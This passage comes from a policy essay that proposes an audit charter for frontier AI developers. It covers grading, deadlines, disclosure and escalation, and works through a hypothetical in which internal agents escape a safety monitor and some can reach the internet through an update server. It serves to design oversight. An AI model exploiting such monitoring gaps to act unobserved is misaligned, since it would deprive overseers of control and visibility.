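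The charter should require the audit body to send each finding to the chair of the board committee, the head of internal audit and the safety officer on the same day. Sending more copies increases the risk of a leak, but it prevents any one recipient from quietly suppressing the finding.

### Grading

If the audit body doesn't grade its findings, a board may receive forty of them and spend its meeting on the easy ones. American audit inspectors decide whether a fault in an accounting firm deserves formal criticism by considering how serious it is and how likely it is to occur elsewhere. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) calls these considerations magnitude and likelihood. For the unmonitored agents, magnitude depends on what those agents can reach, and likelihood depends on how many other queues the company has forgotten.

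Three grades of finding are enough. A critical finding describes a fault that could contribute to severe harm now, a serious one describes a control that doesn't work as the company believes, and everything else is minor. The auditor should choose the grade, because the grade determines the deadlines. The company may dispute the grade in writing, but this doesn't pause the deadlines. An auditor who wants attention may inflate grades, so a second auditor should regrade a sample each year.

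### The deadline and form of the reply

A deadline tied to the next launch would suit AI companies better than a fixed number of days, but it doesn't help if that launch is a year away. The charter can set both deadlines and apply whichever comes first. The events that count for the first deadline, called "gates" here, are the release of a model, the start of a training run above an agreed size, and the first use of a new model by agents inside the company.

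The company should say whether it accepts the recommendation, accepts part of it, will act later or declines. It should give a reason for anything short of acceptance, and name a responsible person and a date for anything it promises. It may ask once for more time to study the question. Meta's habit of answering the Oversight Board with "assessing feasibility" shows why companies should not get a second extension. Short deadlines will pull engineers off other work and make some answers hasty, so only the more serious grades should have them.

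### Checking the fix and the 12-month rule

The auditor should decide when a fault has been fixed, as the NTSB does, using a test written into the finding. This requires a return visit, and the auditor may be reluctant to accept a repair it would have designed differently.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors", has a rule that rewards accounting firms for passing such a check. Its reports on individual audits are public from the start. Its criticisms of a firm's quality control, the system meant to keep all the firm's audits sound, stay private for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) says that inspectors expect a written plan from the firms they inspect every year within 60 days. They then judge the repair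 by five criteria:

- whether the firm changed anything
- whether the change addresses the criticism and, where necessary, its cause
- whether the design could work and covers enough of the firm
- whether the firm put it into operation within the 12 months, or made as much progress as it reasonably could
- whether it has worked, or should in time

If the staff recommend rejection and the Board agrees, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the decision. The criticism becomes public unless the SEC overturns the decision. The firm chooses its own remedy throughout, because the Board assumes each firm knows best how to run itself. Defenders of referral make a similar argument about AI companies.

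The PCAOB's guidance does not say how often firms make repairs in time. The most useful evidence is the PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper that covers 34 firms and has not been endorsed by the Board. It found that firms were far more likely to satisfy the Board on a first criticism than on a repeated one. Failed repairs included training that only two of seven senior reviewers attended and a checklist that covered only the parts of an audit that the inspectors had mentioned.

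The PCAOB still publishes criticisms that firms don't fix within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, it added such criticisms to two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). But it has sometimes been slow, and published its criticisms of Deloitte's quality control in October 2011, more than two years after the firm's deadline. The PCAOB can also fine accounting firms and bar them from auditing listed companies, so fear of embarrassment may not be the only reason firms respond.

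An AI auditor could copy the private period and the criteria, but 12 months is far too long for a field with a major release every 110 days. The rule also keeps a criticism secret permanently if the firm fixes it, so competitors with the same fault don't learn about it. A charter should therefore require the auditor to publish fixed findings too, after a delay.

### Publication and the 90-day deadline

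Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, a compromise between publishing immediately and letting the company veto publication. They report a software flaw privately to its maker and set a deadline, commonly 90 days away, after which they publish whether or not the maker has fixed it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has followed such a policy for years. If the maker issues a fix within the 90 days, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Since July 2025, the team has also been trying out an early notice. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details.

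Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and the makers had fixed 351 of them (93%) by early 2022. In 2021 the average fix took 52 days, down from about 80 in 2018. Of the 2021 flaws, 14% needed the 14-day grace period after the deadline, and only one went past it.

These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the repairs, because makers would have fixed many of the flaws anyway. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang provided better evidence in 2010 by comparing software makers' behaviour before and after flaws became public. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

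The comparison with software overstates how well referral would work for AI, for two reasons. First, fixing software usually costs much less than retraining a model or postponing a launch. Second, a researcher who buys a program can examine it without the maker's permission, but an AI auditor needs the developer to grant access, so the contract has to include the right to publish from the beginning.

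The company should be able to propose cuts to the public report that would keep a reader from exploiting a fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration when the company and the auditor disagree, and a statement from the auditor that any public summary is fair. A dispute should not delay the rest of the report. If the arbitrator hasn't decided by the publication date, the auditor can publish the undisputed parts and say how much is missing.

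### Unanswered findings and Section 10A

A finding that gets no answer can stay with the auditor, go to the full board or go to someone outside the company. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, takes a financial auditor through all these stages when it finds signs that a listed company has broken the law:

1. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
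2. If the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign, it reports directly to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It must do this even if it resigns.

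Using the board's failure to send a copy as the trigger is clever because the auditor does not have to decide whether the board's behaviour is bad enough to justify going to the authorities. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in the report. AI auditors would need similar protection. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price falls after an honest report.

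Auditors seldom reach the last stages. GAO counted only 29 of these reports to the SEC between 1996 and May 2003. This may be because boards nearly always act once they know what comes next, or because auditors avoid reaching a conclusion that would start the process. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

A private charter can copy the steps but not their legal force. It also has to name an outside recipient for the findings, and the Accord doesn't provide one. For a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office is a candidate. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Super Intelligence Force must produce a report within 120 days of its creation in October. The Force might suggest a suitable office in the United States in that report. Until then, a panel of retired judges and engineers could receive the findings,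 though it could do little with them except publish.

Strictly speaking, this clause makes the audit more than referral-only, but the company agrees to the conditions in advance and still decides what to do about the fault. A founder who wants a purely internal arrangement would have to send findings no further than the full board.

### A model charter

The following charter combines these choices. The time limits are a proposal and should be adjusted after a year's experience.

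| Choice | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | A shared fund draws an auditor from an approved list for one three-year term and pays from money collected in advance | The company may distrust the auditor |
| Dismissal | Only for listed causes; both sides publish their accounts within four business days | A mediocre auditor may stay |
| Scope | The auditor proposes a yearly plan and the committee approves it; the auditor may ask for more and publishes refusals | Less predictable work for staff |
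| Recipients | Committee chair, head of internal audit and safety officer, on the same day | More chances of a leak |
| Grade | The auditor grades findings as critical, serious or minor | Grades may creep upwards |
| Reply | Within 3, 14 or 30 days, according to grade, and before the next gate | Hasty answers |
| Refusal | Committee members sign the reasons for refusing a critical or serious finding | Directors may want legal advice first |
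| Repair | Within 14 days if critical, 60 if serious, or by the next gate if that is sooner; minor faults by the next yearly audit | Work may crowd out other repairs |
| Check | The auditor closes the finding after running the test written into it | A return visit |
| Publication | A short notice after 7 days; the report 30 days after the repair, or on the repair deadline if the fault remains | Bad publicity, some of it unfair |
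| Escalation | Silence, or a refusal that the auditor disputes, goes to the full board, which has five business days; then to the outside recipient | The company loses control of who knows |

Suppose the auditor delivers its finding about the job queue on Monday 5 April 2027 and grades it serious. The company plans to start a large training run on 17 May. That is a gate, so the deadline is 17 May instead of 4 June, when the ordinary 60-day limit would have expired. For its test, the auditor picks 300 agents at random from the records of the company's computers and looks for each one in the monitor's logs. All 300 must be there. If 1% of agents were still escaping the monitor, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

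| Date (2027) | If the company fixes the fault | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | The auditor delivers the finding | The same |
| 12 April | The auditor publishes a notice: one serious finding about monitoring, repair due 17 May | The same |
| 19 April | The company accepts, names an engineer and promises a repair by 7 May | The company declines, and the committee signs its reasons |
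| 26 April | Work continues | The auditor disputes one of the reasons and writes to the full board |
| 3 May | Work continues | The board supports the refusal |
| 4 May | Work continues | The auditor sends the finding to the outside recipient |
| 10 May | The first sample fails, with two agents missing | No change |
| 14 May | A new sample of 300 passes, and the auditor closes the finding | No change |
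| 17 May | The training run starts | The training run starts, and the auditor publishes its report |
| 13 June | The auditor publishes its report | The fault remains |

### When the company fixes the fault

The first repair connects the old queue but misses a backup copy of it, which still starts a few agents each day. The company reported the work as finished on 7 May, believing that it was. The auditor finds the agents in its sample, and the second repair takes two days. If the company had been allowed to close the finding itself, those agents would have run unmonitored through the whole training run.

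The June report says that one agent in eight had run without monitoring, how long this lasted, and that the first repair was incomplete. It omits the queue's name and the commands that start jobs in it. Those details are nearly harmless once the company has fixed the fault, but another developer might be using the same software with the fault still unfixed. The auditor can warn other developers privately during the 30 days before publication.

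### When the company refuses

The company refuses because the repair would delay the run by three weeks and because, it says, agents in the old queue cannot reach the internet. The second would be a good reason if it were true, but the auditor tests it and finds that some of the agents can reach the internet through a server that stores software updates. The company replies that this is unlikely to matter and offers to make the repair in July.

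On 17 May the auditor publishes the finding, the signed reasons, its own reply about internet access and the fact that the company started the run with the fault still unfixed. A reader can judge the decision from that. The public version does not identify the queue, the update server or the agents that can use it, because an intruder, a dishonest employee or one of the company's own agents could use these details to avoid the monitor. They stay private until the auditor confirms a repair. The committee and the outside recipient have the full text, so the company can't claim that the missing details would have justified its decision.

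Publicity may or may not change the company's mind. The charter makes exposure almost certain, but the size of the penalty depends on how customers, investors and officials react. If none of them cares about an internal job queue, the company loses very little.

### Objections to the charter

Auditors may still soften their findings. The charter takes away the company's power over their pay and renewal, but it also gives cautious auditors a new reason to grade a finding "minor", because a "serious" grade now triggers deadlines and publicity. The yearly regrading should catch some of this, especially if the second auditor doesn't see the original grades. The outside recipient could also keep the first draft of each finding, which would show what changed after the company commented. However, the frontier AI field is small, so the second auditor may be a friend of the first.

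Companies may respond by withholding information. Publishing refused requests discourages open refusals, but the auditor can't request a document it doesn't know exists. Letting employees report confidentially to the head of internal audit, who would pass the reports to the outside auditor, would help a little, but the charter can't reliably prevent deliberate concealment.

Deadlines can also encourage cosmetic fixes, as the PCAOB's experience shows. A firm with a year to satisfy an inspector will tend to choose a remedy that looks finished by then, such as a training course. The PCAOB's staff respond by asking for evidence that the remedy fits the cause, and they write that good results in later inspections can't make up for a badly designed remedy. An AI auditor can often do better by testing the outcome directly, for example by checking that 300 randomly chosen agents appear in a log,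 which is hard to fake.

Even outcome measures can mislead once a company knows them in advance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the improvement in the large accounting firms' inspection results between the 2024 and 2025 cycles "remarkable" and asks in its title whether it is "too good to be true". The improvement may be genuine. To check whether a developer has really improved, an AI auditor should vary its test and repeat it unannounced some months later. Desai mentions a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter.

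A company can also launch before its deadline for replying to a finding. The gates deal with the ordinary case, in which the company has already received a finding and scheduled a launch. They work less well if the auditor discovers the fault two days before the launch, because that is too little time to write a sensible reply. The charter could require 30 days' notice of each gate, so that the auditor knows when to finish. A company might still bring a launch forward to respond to a competitor. That would break the charter, and the auditor could say so the same day, but the model would already have been released.

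### Defects that only a power to stop could cure

The company in the example understood the finding, heard that one of its reasons was wrong, and went ahead anyway. Changing the deadlines or the list of recipients would not have prevented that. A better charter can only remove excuses such as ignorance and delay, though that may be enough to get most faults fixed.

Publication also comes too late to prevent fast or irreversible harm, such as the three-day attack on Hugging Face or the release of a dangerous model's weights. Somebody would need the power to stop the run or the release while the finding is still being disputed. That power would help only if its holder learned of the fault in time and was right about it, but a charter that doesn't grant it provides no way to intervene at that point.

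A charter also cannot remove competitive pressure. If several companies answer that they will delay only if the others do, a shared fund might help their auditors notice the pattern, but it could not make the companies delay together.

Finally, a company that joined voluntarily can leave. The charter can require a year's notice and a public explanation, and a contract can make early withdrawal expensive. But a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to break the contract, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause shows that a company may withdraw even a prominent safety promise when it thinks circumstances have changed. Companies are most likely to leave when there is a finding they badly want to avoid, and only a law could make them stay.
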